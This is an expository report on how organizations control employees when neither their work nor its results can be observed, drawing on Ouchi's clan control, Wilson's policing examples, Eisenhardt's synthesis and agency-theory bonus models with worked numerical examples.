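# Organizational control when neither the work nor its results can be observed

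## What managers can observe, and why it decides how they control

Organizational control is how an organization gets people who want partly different things to serve a common purpose. A warehouse worker may want an easier shift while the employer wants orders shipped, and a surgeon may want more interesting cases while the hospital wants beds free by evening. Management scholars, economists and political scientists have all studied this problem, and they agree that what managers can do about it depends heavily on what they can observe.

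The definition above follows Ouchi (1979), who described the problem in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* as getting cooperation from people or units with "only partially congruent objectives". If members wanted exactly what the organization wants, nobody would have to check on them. Sitkin, Cardinal and Bijlsma-Frankema, in *Control is fundamental*, describe the same problem from the manager's side, as bringing employees' abilities, activities and performance into line with the organization's goals. Some sociologists use the word "control" more widely, for power or for all the influence that members have over one another, but the managerial sense is the relevant one here. Ouchi's paper is old, but two of the three editors, writing with Chris Long, contend that research on control has made little substantial progress since his work of the 1970s and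 1980s.

Managers usually control people by watching what they do or measuring what they achieve. Ouchi held that managers can monitor only employees' behavior and the results of that behavior. Many jobs are hard to control in either way. Research scientists and child protection workers are the standard examples. Safety staff at companies that develop artificial intelligence may be another, since the accidents they most want to prevent may not have happened yet.

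### Work and results

Suppose two police officers spend a night patrolling a district. Their work consists of answering calls, stopping a few cars, breaking up a fight outside a bar and writing reports. The city pays for this work to get results, namely less crime and streets where people feel safe walking home. But crime also depends on other things, such as rain, so it can rise after a diligent shift or fall after a lazy one.

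A sergeant can learn about the work by riding along or reading the reports, but has to look at the district to learn about the results. Neither inspection can replace the other unless somebody knows how patrolling affects crime. Wilson (1993) argues in *The Problem of Defining Agency Success* that police behavior affects public order and safety only partially, if at all, so nobody should automatically blame the police for a rise in robberies or credit them for a fall. Departments therefore use proxies, which are measurable things that stand in for a result they cannot measure. The usual ones are response times, arrest rates and clearance rates (the share of recorded crimes that the police count as solved). Wilson points out that these nearly always describe process, which means that departments are presenting measures of work as if they were results.

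The distinction is simple, but writers use conflicting terms for it. Ouchi would call the patrol "behavior" and the level of crime an "output". *Control* (Eisenhardt, 1985), which sets Ouchi's theory beside the economics of contracts, keeps "behavior" but changes "output" to "outcome". James Q. Wilson, the political scientist behind the remarks on policing, used "outputs" in *Bureaucracy* (1989) for the patrol itself. In Wilson's scheme, as *New Zealand Productivity Commission Internship* (Tavich, 2017) defines it, outputs are the work an organization carries out and the goods and services it produces, and outcomes are the effects of that work on communities and society. So when Ouchi recommends controlling people by their outputs, he means judging them by their results, but a reader trained in public administration could take him to mean counting their activities, which is nearly the opposite.

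| Meaning | Ouchi | Eisenhardt | Wilson, in Tavich's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people do day to day | behavior | behavior | outputs |
| What this changes in the world | outputs | outcomes | outcomes |

Current research on the police still uses "outputs" and "outcomes" in Wilson's sense. *Investigating Police Productivity* (2024), a review that draws on more than 250 works, traces how police budgets become "activities (outputs)" and then societal outcomes. New Zealand put both words into law in its Public Finance Act of 1989, where their meanings shifted again. Tavich notes that the Act's outputs sit at a higher level than Wilson's, closer to the number of children a social worker saw than to what the social worker did with each child. The Act's outcomes are closer to intermediate goals than to the final effect, which may take years. Gregory (2000), in *Getting better but feeling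 worse*, objected to the legal split itself, arguing that departments will put their energy into whichever of the two they can measure.

From here on, "work" means what people do day to day, and "results" means what that work changes in the world. This report keeps Ouchi's terms "behavior control" and "output control" because most of the literature uses them. Behavior control means prescribing how people should do the work and checking that they did it that way. Output control means measuring results and rewarding or correcting people based on them.

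### Why a result may be unobservable

Some results, such as safety, order and the pleasantness of a neighborhood, have no unit and cannot be measured with an instrument, though residents notice when they are gone. Businesses have a milder form of this problem. Ouchi remarked that no accounting figure fully captures a department's performance. Eisenhardt gives the example of a computer factory, where anyone can count the units shipped, but measuring morale and product quality as well soon gets expensive. In most real cases, as in the factory, only part of the result is easy to count.

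Other results are measurable but arrive too late. A company can establish what a scientific discovery was worth to it, but Ouchi estimated that this may take ten, twenty or even fifty years, and the research director has to set salaries and budgets long before then. The Behn Report, a newsletter on public management, gives the example of public health. An agency may need years or decades to make a visible difference to citizens' health, partly because citizens first have to change their habits, and few employees are motivated by a statistic that might move slightly in twenty years. Much shorter delays can cause the same problem if nobody records the result. Wilson mentions good inner-city high schools whose graduates find solid jobs a year or two after leaving. The school may never learn how many did, because no routine reporting system collects the figure.

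Even when a result is visible and timely, it may be impossible to tell who caused it. Examples include crime rates and hospital recoveries, which Wilson thought may reflect patients' own habits more than anything the hospital does. In social services, the family, the school and several other agencies all influence what becomes of a child, so crediting one organization with the outcome is very hard, as Tavich explains. The same difficulty exists inside an organization. Ouchi observed that teamwork in a general hospital makes it nearly impossible to evaluate one person's contribution precisely. The two problems are separate, since a hospital might have excellent evidence that its heart unit saves lives and still not know which of the nurses are good. Whenever it is unclear who caused a result, luck also affects the assessment, because good outcomes can follow poor effort and poor outcomes can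 follow good effort, as Eisenhardt notes.

Finally, a result may be measurable, prompt and easy to trace, but still useless to a manager because it hardly ever happens. If one chemical plant has a 1 in 100 chance of a disastrous accident each year and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance, the first has about an 82 percent chance of getting through twenty years without a disaster, and the second about 98 percent. An inspector who starts with even odds on which plant he is visiting, and then learns that it has had no disasters in twenty years, should move only to about 55 to 45 in favor of the safer one. To reach odds of ten to one, he would need roughly 250 years without a disaster, which is longer than either plant is likely to exist.

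Writers on control have paid less attention to rarity than to the other obstacles. The nearest case in Ouchi is the Apollo moon program. Its result was easy to observe, since the capsule either came back or did not, yet he expected managers to control the work instead, with hundreds of ground controllers monitoring every step, because even one failure would have been unacceptable. His reason is the severity of failure rather than its rarity, but the two tend to go together, because people work hard to prevent disasters and so too few happen to compile statistics on.

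Prevention can be hard to see even when the events being prevented are common. The policing scholar Malcolm Sparrow, as reported in the magazine Governing, argues that a department that spots crime problems early and stops them from growing will have no large fall in crime to show for it, because large falls are possible only where crime has first got out of control. On the usual figures, a department that let crime grow and then reduced it could therefore look better than one that never let it grow.

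Managers can sometimes fix much of this. Wilson believed that the search for good citywide measures of policing was doomed but small-scale measures could work. A department could pick a neighborhood, choose a specific problem such as a bar with frequent brawls, and compare conditions before and after it acted. It could survey residents by telephone, track calls from a particular address, or hire a local to count drug dealers and panhandlers at set hours. He conceded that some of the crime might move next door, but he thought the evidence showed that usually much less than all of it does. This approach helps managers attribute results and, in part, measure them. Intermediate goals help when results come late, provided that they lead to the final goal. Rare events are harder to deal with, because dividing a city into small areas makes them even rarer in each one.

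### Who is looking

What people can observe also depends on their position. The two officers know what they did on their shift. Their sergeant knows some of it, and the chief reads a summary. The mayor and the public see the crime figures and hear about the occasional scandal.

People inside an organization can go and look for themselves. Wilson called this "soaking and poking", and noted that the principals of the more effective public schools almost always do it. He also thought that heads of private organizations have more chance to do it than heads of public ones. A regulator, a legislature or a newspaper depends much more on the organization's written records, which are a biased selection. Ouchi contrasts a company's accounts, which a newcomer can consult at once, with the traditions of the United States Senate, which a new senator takes years to learn. The accounts are easier to read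 but far less complete than the traditions.

New Zealand's experience suggests that more paperwork does not close this gap. The country's reforms required departments to report on their performance in much more detail than before. In 1999 its State Services Commission reviewed the system and found, in a passage Gregory quotes, that layers of requirements had made it highly complex, that ministers and Parliament had difficulty getting an overview of a department's performance, and that the formal documents still lacked important information. Gregory is a declared critic of the reforms, but the finding comes from the government's own body. He suspected that Parliament would gain more from giving its committees better means to investigate departments directly.

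Most control theory takes the position of a manager inside the organization. Sitkin and colleagues summarize a complaint by Laurie Kirsch and Vivek Choudhury that research following Ouchi considers only the controller's point of view. The problem is slightly different for a regulator. A regulator is also a controller, but it has to control a whole organization and can observe much less of it than the organization's managers can.

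### The grid

The idea that control depends on what managers can observe goes back to the American organization theorist James D. Thompson. In 1967 he proposed that the basis on which an organization can assess its people depends on how well it understands which actions cause the results it wants and how clear its goals are. As Eisenhardt reconstructs the reasoning, managers who know which actions succeed can specify those actions and check that people perform them, and managers who can state their goals clearly can check whether people reach them.

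For the purposes of control, work is visible only if the manager can both observe it and tell good work from bad. A sergeant could sit in the back of a patrol car every night for a year and still not know whether stopping a particular driver made the district safer. Results are visible when somebody can measure them in time to act, trace them to the people responsible, and see enough of them to tell skill from luck. A clear goal does not guarantee this, so Eisenhardt moves too quickly from clear goals to measurable outcomes. A corporate laboratory may have a clear goal, such as discoveries that lead to products it can sell, and still wait decades to find out whether it succeeded.

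With those meanings, any task falls somewhere in this grid:

| | Results visible | Results not visible |
|---|---|---|
| **Work visible** | | |
| **Work not visible** | | |

The boundaries between the cells are not sharp. Tavich tried to place the tasks of New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development in Wilson's version of the grid and drew the lines between cells as dashes. Paying income support to older people seemed easy to observe, but preventing fraud in those payments leaves more to an official's discretion and is harder to see. The ministry had tasks in all four cells, so the grid is better for classifying tasks than whole organizations. Wilson had also advised using it "with caution".

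Ouchi assigned a form of control to each cell, and Wilson assigned a kind of agency. Both had the most trouble with the lower right-hand cell, because managers there cannot reliably check either the work or its results.

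## Ouchi's answer: choose people who share the aim

William Ouchi's answer for the lower right-hand cell is to choose people who share the organization's aims, reinforce those aims through training and common customs, and otherwise check on them very little. He called this clan control. He begins his explanation with the parts distribution division of a large company, where he had worked for two years and been puzzled by the staffing.

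### A purchasing office and a warehouse

The division's purchasing department had 22 employees, including three managers, and bought about 100,000 different items a year from some 3,000 manufacturers. The warehouse, which stored the items and shipped them to customers, had about 1,400 employees, including about 150 managers. Ouchi asked why judging the items' price and quality took so many fewer people than storing and shipping them.

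A purchasing agent sent a description of the item to three or four manufacturers and asked each for a price. He considered the quotes along with what he knew of each supplier's honesty and past performance, and placed the order. He did not have to study how a supplier made the part or whether someone could make it more cheaply, because competition gave the bidders good reason to work that out. His supervisor only had to check that he was keeping costs down. Ouchi calls this a market mechanism. A competitive price reflects a comparison between buyers and sellers, so the person using it needs little other information.

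The warehouse foreman had no such shortcut. He watched the pickers, who collected the items, and the packers, who checked and boxed them. He asked people why they were doing a job a particular way, moved them to other jobs, and looked at each worker's output record at the end of the day. Written rules limited his authority and theirs. Ouchi calls this a bureaucratic mechanism, in the sociologist Max Weber's neutral sense. A rule contains less information than a price because it is only a standard. A manager still has to observe what somebody did, put a value on it and compare it with the standard, which takes time.

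To show why the warehouse could not simply switch to prices, Ouchi imagines a manager who tries to pay a price for every task and ends up rebuilding the bureaucracy he was trying to replace. Many of the tasks are partly unique, so they have no market price to copy. The manager cannot sample finished work as easily as a buyer samples delivered parts, so he writes performance standards and appoints supervisors to apply them. Where several people share a task, the supervisors must judge who contributed what. When a job becomes urgent and he cannot work out the right price for it, he lets the supervisors order people to do it.

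This argument is convincing, but the headcounts support it less well than Ouchi suggests. Most of the 1,400 warehouse employees were not managers, and moving goods takes workers under any form of control. Purchasing had slightly more supervision, with one manager for every six other employees compared with one for every eight in the warehouse. The real saving was outside the division, because nobody in purchasing had to study how the 3,000 manufacturers made their products.

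Somebody also has to control the foreman, whose job is subtler than a picker's. The warehouse manager could check his schedules, budgets and inventory, but those checks require still more watching. Or he could promote only workers who are strongly committed to the firm's aims, and try to keep them committed. Once he knows his foremen are trying to do the right things, he can drop much of the auditing. This is the clan mechanism on a small scale. Ouchi uses "clan" for people who have absorbed the values of one organization. When people in one occupation absorb the same values across many employers, as doctors and nurses do, he calls them a profession.

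Real organizations mix all three. The purchasing agents used a market to control suppliers, but they worked for a salary under a boss who reminded them never to accept gifts.

### What each mechanism needs

Each mechanism works only if people already agree on certain things and have a certain kind of information.

| Mechanism | What people must agree on | What information they use |
|---|---|---|
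| Market | Reciprocity | Prices |
| Bureaucracy | Reciprocity, legitimate authority | Rules |
| Clan | Reciprocity, legitimate authority, shared values and beliefs | Traditions |

Reciprocity here means anyone caught cheating can expect punishment from the whole community, not just the victim. Without it, buyers and sellers would have to spend so much on contracts and checking that many markets would fail. Legitimate authority means that employees accept, within limits, a superior's right to direct and inspect their work in exchange for pay. A bureaucracy needs this because no rulebook covers everything. In Ouchi's illustration, managers write rules for 90 percent of events and settle the other 10 percent by giving orders.

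Members of a clan have to agree about much more, including what generally counts as proper behavior, but they can manage without a large staff of accountants. Ouchi's example is the *hui* and the *tanomoshi*, lending societies in which Chinese Americans and Japanese Americans financed one another's new businesses. Because members knew so much about each other, they could make loans that would have been far too risky for a bank, and they left even the interest rate unstated. Membership depended on birth, so every borrower belonged to a network of relatives and acquaintances who upheld the same values.

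Ouchi compares the market to a trout and the clan to a salmon because both need uncommon conditions to survive. He compares bureaucracy to a catfish, which is clumsy and ugly but can live almost anywhere. A bureaucracy can take in people with very different values and keep working when they leave.

An organization can spend its money searching for people who already have the right skills and values, or it can hire more or less anyone and pay to instruct and monitor them. Ouchi thought that obvious monitoring offends people's sense of autonomy, so they comply without enthusiasm and then need even closer supervision. He saw no moral objection to selecting people who already share the aim, but he was uneasy about training employees into new beliefs when they have few other jobs to go to, as in a company town.

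### The four examples

Ouchi illustrated the four cells of the grid with four organizations:

| | Results visible | Results not visible |
|---|---|---|
| **Work visible** | Apollo program: behavior or output control | Tin-can plant: behavior control |
| **Work not visible** | Women's boutique: output control | Research laboratory: clan control |

Ouchi calls the vertical dimension "knowledge of the transformation process", meaning how well managers know which actions produce the desired result. Eisenhardt calls this task programmability. By this measure, the laboratory chemists' work counts as not visible even if their director watches them closely.

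In the tin-can plant, managers know exactly which steps make a good can, so they can watch the workers and machines and be confident about the cans without looking at them. The plant is an odd example of a result that is hard to measure, since anyone can count cans and test a few. A hospital department that sterilizes surgical instruments would be a better example. Nobody can see whether a scalpel is sterile, and handling it for a test could contaminate it, so the staff check that the sterilizer held the right temperature for the right time.

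The boutique has the opposite problem. Nobody can write down what makes a good fashion buyer, so rules for buyers would be useless. But the store can measure how far it had to mark down each buyer's leftover dresses, how quickly her stock sold and how much profit it made. A superior reads these figures and orders corrections. This is output control run by a bureaucracy, so such control does not require a market.

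Apollo could have used either form of control, and Ouchi's rule for such cases is to choose the cheaper one. For Apollo, that meant employing hundreds of ground controllers, because output control works by letting people fail and then correcting them, and its cost includes those failures. A boutique that learns from a bad season loses money on some dresses, but a space program that learned this way would lose crews, which made the cost prohibitive for Apollo.

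The same reasoning applies to any organization that cannot tolerate a failure, but only if its managers know the right steps. Ouchi overstated that knowledge when he called it perfect for Apollo. When an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13 in 1970, ground controllers had to improvise procedures while the crew was in flight. If managers do not fully know how to prevent a failure, neither form of control is enough, even though everyone would notice the failure. In practice, they are in nearly the same position as the laboratory director.

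### Selection, training and ceremony

Ouchi had already studied behavior and output control in a 1975 survey with M. A. Maguire. Neither kind of control suits a research laboratory. No set of rules leads reliably to a breakthrough, and early figures are a poor basis for encouraging some scientists and discouraging others, because the value of a discovery may not be clear for decades. Ouchi concluded that the laboratory has no "rational" form of control, by which he meant control based on measuring behavior or results.

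Instead, the laboratory selects a few people who have all had long professional training. Universities have spent years testing their ability and teaching them what scientists ought to care about, so the employer gets values along with skills. Hospitals benefit in the same way, because doctors' and nurses' certificates are evidence of their integrity as well as their technical competence. This matters because so much of their work is too ambiguous to audit.

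Ceremonies maintain these values after hiring. Ouchi's examples are "hazing" new members in seminars, traveling to meetings of professional societies and writing articles for learned journals. These activities are occasions for rewarding people who show the attitudes likely to lead to success, not measures of whether the laboratory is succeeding. They also remind everyone of the purpose "even if they can't tell whether or not they are achieving it".

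An organization that judges people by their values can tolerate large differences in how they work. This helps when nobody knows the best method, because people will try several. These differences also make the control hard to see. Ouchi describes an eager young manager who finds no controls, starts installing a bureaucratic or market system, and runs into the ceremonies that already served as controls. An outside inspector could easily make the same mistake, or the opposite one of assuming that an organization has a strong culture because its ceremonies are impressive.

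The scientists may have absorbed their profession's values rather than the company's. By Ouchi's own definitions, their training makes them members of a profession, and the company still has to turn them into a clan. A chemist who has learned to revere journals may prefer a publishable problem to a profitable one. In *Concepts of Organizational Culture and Presumed Links to Efficiency* (1989), the organization theorist Mats Alvesson raised a broader version of this objection against writers on corporate culture. Different groups in a company tend to hold different norms. His example is the shop floor, where workers commonly share a norm of restricting output. Top management probably does not share it. So a group can have strong common values and still act against its employer's interests.

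Another difficulty is that colleagues see only the attitudes a person displays. Ouchi concedes that ceremonial control can monitor only attitudes, values and beliefs. Seminar performance can become another proxy, because a scientist who wants promotion could ask sharp questions in every seminar without caring whether the company ever gets a product out of the work.

### Ambiguity and incongruence

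The 1979 grid leaves out how far members' aims differ from the organization's. Ouchi (1980), in *Markets, Bureaucracies, and Clans*, called this goal incongruence and made it one of the theory's two main variables. The other is performance ambiguity, or how hard it is to determine what each person's contribution is worth.

The two variables matter because people cooperate only if they think the exchange is fair. Ouchi uses the term "transaction cost" for anything they do to satisfy themselves that it is, such as hiring valuers, writing long contracts or auditing one another. In theory, the 10,000 people in a steel mill could all be independent traders who sell half-finished steel to each other. But steelmaking is so integrated that they would find it very hard to agree on what each had added. Their transaction costs are lower if they become employees, accept direction and trust the company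 to divide the rewards.

To keep these costs down, an organization has to reduce either ambiguity or incongruence. Markets are efficient when ambiguity is low, even if people want very different things. Bureaucracies suit cases where both are moderately high. But when tasks become unique or closely intertwined, any standard a supervisor applies will be arbitrary, and employees will see it as unfair. Ouchi's remedy is the clan, which can tolerate high ambiguity because incongruence is low. He cites Japanese firms that hired inexperienced workers, taught them to treat the company's goals as their own, and paid them according to length of service and number of dependents, which are easy to establish without measuring performance.

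Members of a clan still evaluate each other. Ouchi says close coworkers pick up subtle signals about who is performing well, but cannot turn them into explicit measures that an outsider could verify. Work that the director cannot observe may therefore be fairly visible to close colleagues, in which case clan control depends on their observation as well as on trust. The director, and even more so a regulator, has to rely on the colleagues' judgment.

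It also makes clans fragile. If some members begin to pursue their own interests, nobody can stop them with audits or strict contracts, because there is no evidence that would hold up in a dispute. Ouchi concludes that any tendency toward opportunism will be destructive in a clan. In a bureaucracy, by contrast, some opportunism is expected, and supervisors are there to deal with it.

If ambiguity and incongruence are both very high, the clan fails as well. Ouchi says he can only speculate about this case, but suggests that control may be purely ceremonial, as the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan had argued about school systems. This is an important change from the 1979 paper, which put ritual, ceremony and clan control together in one cell. The later version divides that cell into two situations that could look much the same from outside. Ceremonies help keep an aim alive when people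 share it, but they may also continue when people don't, and the organization then survives because society believes in its purpose.

### An argument by elimination

In both papers Ouchi arrives at the clan by ruling out everything else. In 1979, after explaining that the laboratory can measure neither behavior nor outputs, he asks "what alternative is there" to careful selection and ceremony. In 1980 he calls the clan "the sole form of mediation remaining" when a bureaucracy fails because performance is too ambiguous. This shows at most that the other mechanisms do not work. The clan may also fail, and in the speculative case in the 1980 paper Ouchi admits that sometimes no mechanism will work.

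Ouchi also argued that when managers cannot measure precisely, a control system that relies on measurement will tend to reward a narrow range of harmful behavior and eventually lead the organization into decline. Clan control avoids this. If he is right, clan control can be the best choice available even if it is not very good, which is a more modest claim than saying it keeps people on course.

An organization also cannot easily tell whether its clan is working. To do so, it would need some measure of work or results, and having one would weaken the argument for relying on a clan. The survival of hospitals, laboratories and universities that use clan control is weak evidence that it works, because Ouchi argued in 1980 that an organization can survive without demonstrating any performance as long as society accepts its objectives. Better evidence would have to come from cases where results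 eventually became visible, or where researchers could measure something that managers could not.

A clan also may not form where managers need one. Ouchi explains clans as an efficient way to cooperate when performance is ambiguous. Alvesson, in *Transaction costs, clans and corporate culture*, examined case studies in which other forces seemed to be involved, and proposed separating clans based on economic cooperation from those based on social integration or blood kinship. The *hui* looks like the kinship type, which an employer cannot reproduce by making its staff relatives. *Investigating the Antecedents of Team-Based Clan Control* addresses how clans form more directly. It looks for conditions that predict clan control in teams, and adds social capital, roughly the relationships and trust among members, to the list. Knowing what produces clan control would help a manager who wants it,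 but would not settle whether the clan then pursues the right aim.

### Growth and turnover

Ouchi writes that clans cannot cope with turnover or with members who differ widely, and that this makes them "all but infeasible" as the central form of control in modern organizations. He adds that evaluation in a clan is subtle and slow, so without high commitment the clan can drift far off course before anyone corrects it. Yet a few pages later he suggests that organizations in the public sector, in services and in fast-growing technologies should perhaps use cultural or clan control. On the next page he says that growth, turnover and specialization all undermine shared goals and favor bureaucracies and markets.

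Closely interdependent work makes individuals harder to assess, which creates the need for a clan. But growth and mobility make it harder for people to develop the common aims a clan depends on. Ouchi treats these as separate forces, so both can be strong in the same company, leaving it in need of a clan but without the means to form one. This is likely to happen in a fast-growing technology company.

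Turnover and growth can quickly reduce the share of a clan's members who know its traditions. In 1980 Ouchi wrote that new members need a number of years to learn an organization's traditions. Suppose it takes three years, and long-serving staff are as likely to leave as new ones. In a firm of constant size that loses 5 percent of its employees a year, about 86 percent of the staff will have been there at least three years. If it loses 20 percent a year, about 51 percent will have. In a firm that loses 20 percent a year and also doubles in size every year, only about 6 percent will have, so most newcomers will be learning the traditions from other newcomers.

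Careful hiring could offset some of this. A company that recruits people who already share its aim does not have to wait three years for them to acquire it. In *Culture and Demography in Organizations*, Harrison and Carroll (2021) simulated a formal model of how hiring, socialization and turnover together shape an organization's culture. They found that entry, exit and growth play a central role, with some effects that would surprise anyone who considered only socialization. Hiring for values is easiest where an established profession has already trained the candidates. A new technology may not have such a profession yet, and a company that needs to double its staff within a year will be tempted to relax its standards.

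Ouchi and Jaeger (1977), in *Type Z Organization*, also described a compromise, a hybrid of American and Japanese firms that they thought would suit a changing American society. According to a summary by the accounting professor James R. Martin, the typical American firm had short-term employment and high turnover, the Japanese firm had lifetime employment, and the hybrid had long-term employment with moderate turnover. The hybrid still requires a stable workforce, but less stable than the Japanese firm's. A company could meet this requirement by persuading people to stay, but rapid growth would still bring in many newcomers.

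By 1980 Ouchi sounded less hopeful. He noted that modern firms that closely resembled clans were typically in technologically advanced or closely integrated industries, where people work in teams and methods change often. But he called shared values and beliefs relatively rare in formal organizations. He also warned that in the public sector and in organizations using new technologies, the pace of change, unstable employment or ambiguous performance might "simply overwhelm all rational control attempts", including combinations of all three mechanisms.

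## Agency theory's answer: buy information, or keep incentives weak

Ouchi treated what a manager can see as a feature of the task. Economists who study contracts instead treat information as something a manager can buy, and ask when it is worth the price. In their approach, called agency theory, a principal, such as an employer or client, delegates work to an agent, such as an employee or lawyer, and cannot fully see the agent's effort. The principal can pay to see more of the work, or can pay the agent by results. If an important part of the job still can't be observed, the best contract is often a fixed wage, with no bonus even for the parts that are easy to measure.

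### Hidden effort

Suppose a chemical plant hires a technician to keep its pumps running. Careful work means fewer breakdowns, but pumps also fail because of faulty parts or cold weather. His manager knows how long the pumps ran but not how hard he worked. If she pays him a flat wage, he may slack off, a problem economists call moral hazard.

Eisenhardt describes two remedies. The manager can buy information about the work, through cost accounting, budgets or another layer of supervision, and pay the technician for what he does. Or she can pay him according to how long the pumps run. That gives him a reason to work hard but makes his income depend on the weather. Most people dislike risk, so he will want higher average pay to accept it. The better remedy depends on whether watching him costs more than measuring the results and compensating him for the risk.

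*Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), lists three cases in which the problem disappears. If luck plays no part, the manager can infer the effort from the result. If the technician does not mind risk, he can in effect rent the pumps, paying the plant a fixed fee and keeping everything they earn. If some result could not happen when the technician had worked properly, the manager can pay a flat wage and impose a severe penalty only for that result.

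The economist James Mirrlees showed that something close to the third case can work even when no result is strictly impossible. If extremely bad results are overwhelming evidence of slacking, the principal can punish only those, very harshly, and leave the agent alone the rest of the time. A disaster is an extremely bad result, but it is rarely such strong evidence. Of the two plants in the opening section, one had a 1 in 100 chance of a disastrous accident each year and the other 1 in 1,000. If the odds were even beforehand, an accident makes them ten to one that the plant is the more dangerous one, so about one punishment in eleven would fall on the safer plant. Mirrlees's scheme also needs penalties with no upper limit, but an employee can lose only a job and some savings, and a company can only go bankrupt.

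The manager also has to decide which information to collect. Holmström (1979), in *Moral Hazard and Observability*, showed that an additional, imperfect signal improves a contract if and only if it provides information about what the agent did that the existing measure does not. His lecture illustrates the rule with burglary insurance. Whether a break-in happened is evidence about the customer's precautions, but the amount stolen may not be. If it isn't, the customer should pay a fixed deductible and the insurer should cover the rest, however large the loss.

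A signal about luck can be as useful as one about effort. If pumps at a neighboring plant failed in the same cold week, the manager has less reason to blame her technician. By this rule, even a very noisy signal is worth having if it is free. If there is a charge for it, the manager has to decide whether it is worth the price.

### Eisenhardt's synthesis

In 1985 Eisenhardt compared this reasoning with Ouchi's. She thought Ouchi accounted for task programmability and the possibility of hiring or training people to share the organization's aims, which the economists did not. The economists contributed the ideas that information is a commodity, available in different amounts at different prices, and that risk is a drawback of output control. She noted that Ouchi's framework ignores uncertainty.

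Combining the two gave her four hypotheses about when an employer will use behavior control instead of output control:

| Behavior control is more likely as... | Reason |
|---|---|
| the task becomes more programmable | Managers can specify the right actions and check them cheaply |
| the organization measures behavior more | Managers already have the information that output control would replace |
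| measuring results becomes more expensive | Output control needs those measurements |
| results become more uncertain | Employees want more pay for bearing the risk |

In the same 1985 paper, she tested these on the pay of salespeople in 54 stores. To keep the test simple, she assumed that employees and employers want different things, which ruled out clan control.

This makes a task's place in the grid partly a matter of choice. Eisenhardt describes four options. An employer can simplify a job until anyone can see whether an employee is doing it properly. It can keep the job complex and pay for budgets, reports and supervisors to monitor the work. It can keep the job complex, judge the employee by one simple measure such as profit, and let the employee bear the risk. Or it can hire and train people who already want what management wants, which takes a long time.

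She goes too far in suggesting that, with enough measures, an organization could evaluate behavior even in the jobs that are hardest to observe. A research director can buy a full account of how her chemists spend their days and still not know which experiments are worth their time. Buying information helps most when the manager knows what good work looks like but can't see whether people are doing it, as with a technician who works alone at night.

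### How large a bonus should be

Economists have a standard formula for how much pay should depend on results. Suppose the technician's pay is s + b·x, where s is his salary, x is the measured result and b is the bonus rate, the share of the result he receives. The result is x = e + noise, where e is his effort and the noise has mean zero and variance σ². Effort costs him c·e²/2, so each additional unit of effort is harder than the last. The parameter r measures how much he dislikes risk.

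His pay averages s + b·e, but it fluctuates with variance b²·σ². Subtracting the costs of effort and risk gives what the job is worth to him:

s + b·e − c·e²/2 − r·b²·σ²/2

One more unit of effort earns him b and costs him c·e, so he works until the two are equal, which gives e = b/c.

The plant receives the result minus his pay, on average e − s − b·e. Adding the two sides together gives the surplus they can share:

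e − c·e²/2 − r·b²·σ²/2

The salary has dropped out, because it only divides the surplus between them. Replacing e with b/c gives

b/c − b²/(2c) − r·b²·σ²/2

The surplus is largest where its rate of change with respect to b is zero, which means 1/c − b/c − r·b·σ² = 0. Solving for b gives

**b = 1/(1 + r·c·σ²)**

The bonus should be smaller when the result is noisier, when the technician dislikes risk more, or when his effort responds less to money (a higher c). The table uses r = 2 and c = 1.

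| | σ² = 0 | σ² = 0.5 | σ² = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best bonus rate | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Effort | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Cost of effort | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.005 |
| Cost of risk | 0 | 0.125 | 0.045 |
| Surplus | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The bottom row also shows how much information is worth. If the manager could see effort directly, she could pay for effort without exposing the technician to any risk, and the surplus would be 0.5. She should therefore pay up to 0.25 for perfect supervision when the variance is 0.5, and up to 0.45 when it is 4.5. This is the logic of Eisenhardt's fourth hypothesis. A better measure of results that cut the variance from 4.5 to 0.5 would add 0.2 to the surplus.

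Evidence for the predicted link between risk and weak bonuses is mixed. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), the background paper for Holmström's prize, cites conflicting studies of chief executives, franchises and sharecropping. The link is hard to test partly because people who don't mind risk may choose risky jobs, where they can accept large bonuses.

The formula assumes that every unit of results earns the same bonus. Holmström defends this with the example of a salesperson who gets a lump sum for reaching a monthly target. If she has already reached it, or has no hope of reaching it, she can save sales for next month. A constant rate gives her no reason to. In 1987 he and the economist Paul Milgrom proved that a constant rate is best when an agent works continuously, can see how the period is going, and dislikes risk equally at every level of income.

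For rare disasters, the formula gives almost no bonus. Suppose one unit of effort would cut the yearly chance of a disaster from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and a disaster costs 111 units, so the effort is worth about one unit, as before. The variance of yearly losses is then about 122 without the effort and 12 with it. With r = 2 and c = 1, the best bonus rate is between 0.4 and 4 percent, and effort is equally small. This is only a rough guide, because the formula assumes that noise follows a bell curve, and losses from disasters do not. But it suggests that rewarding people for years without a disaster would cost a lot and produce very little care.

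### Speed and safety

So far the technician has had only one task. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) considered an agent with several tasks, where a bonus affects how he divides his attention as well as how hard he works. In their main example, rewarding teachers for test scores may lead them to spend more time on what is tested and less on curiosity and clear writing.

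Suppose now that the technician divides his day between servicing pumps (speed) and checking for leaks (safety). Anyone can count the pumps he has serviced, but nobody can tell how carefully he looked for leaks. He finds the tasks equally tiring and is content to work eight hours a day for his salary. Beyond that, each hour is harder than the last, and the extra hours cost him a total of 10 dollars times the square of their number. The day's value in dollars is 100 times the square root of the product of speed hours and safety hours, so the day is worth nothing if he neglects either task completely.

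| Pay | Hours on speed | Hours on safety | Value of the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 4 | 4 | $400 |
| Wage plus $10 per hour of speed | 8.5 | 0 | $0 |
| Wage minus $10 per hour of speed | 0 | 8 | $0 |

With a fixed wage he has no reason to prefer either task, so he splits the day evenly, as the manager asks. With the bonus, an hour of servicing earns him 10 dollars, while an hour of safety checks is just as tiring and earns nothing. He spends all his time on servicing and works half an hour longer, stopping when the bonus no longer makes up for the extra effort. The plant gets more work in total but none of what it needed from him. Even a bonus of one cent an hour would make him stop checking, because he has no other reason to continue.

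Holmström and Milgrom proved that fixed pay is best in cases like this even if the agent does not mind risk. The reason for weak incentives differs from the one in the single-task model, where the bonus shrank because it exposed the agent to luck. Here the manager should ignore the count of pumps even if it is perfectly accurate. They used the result to explain why home remodeling contracts rarely reward builders for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. Homeowners cannot easily measure courtesy or attention to detail. Such rewards are common in commercial construction, where they thought buyers could specify and monitor quality better.

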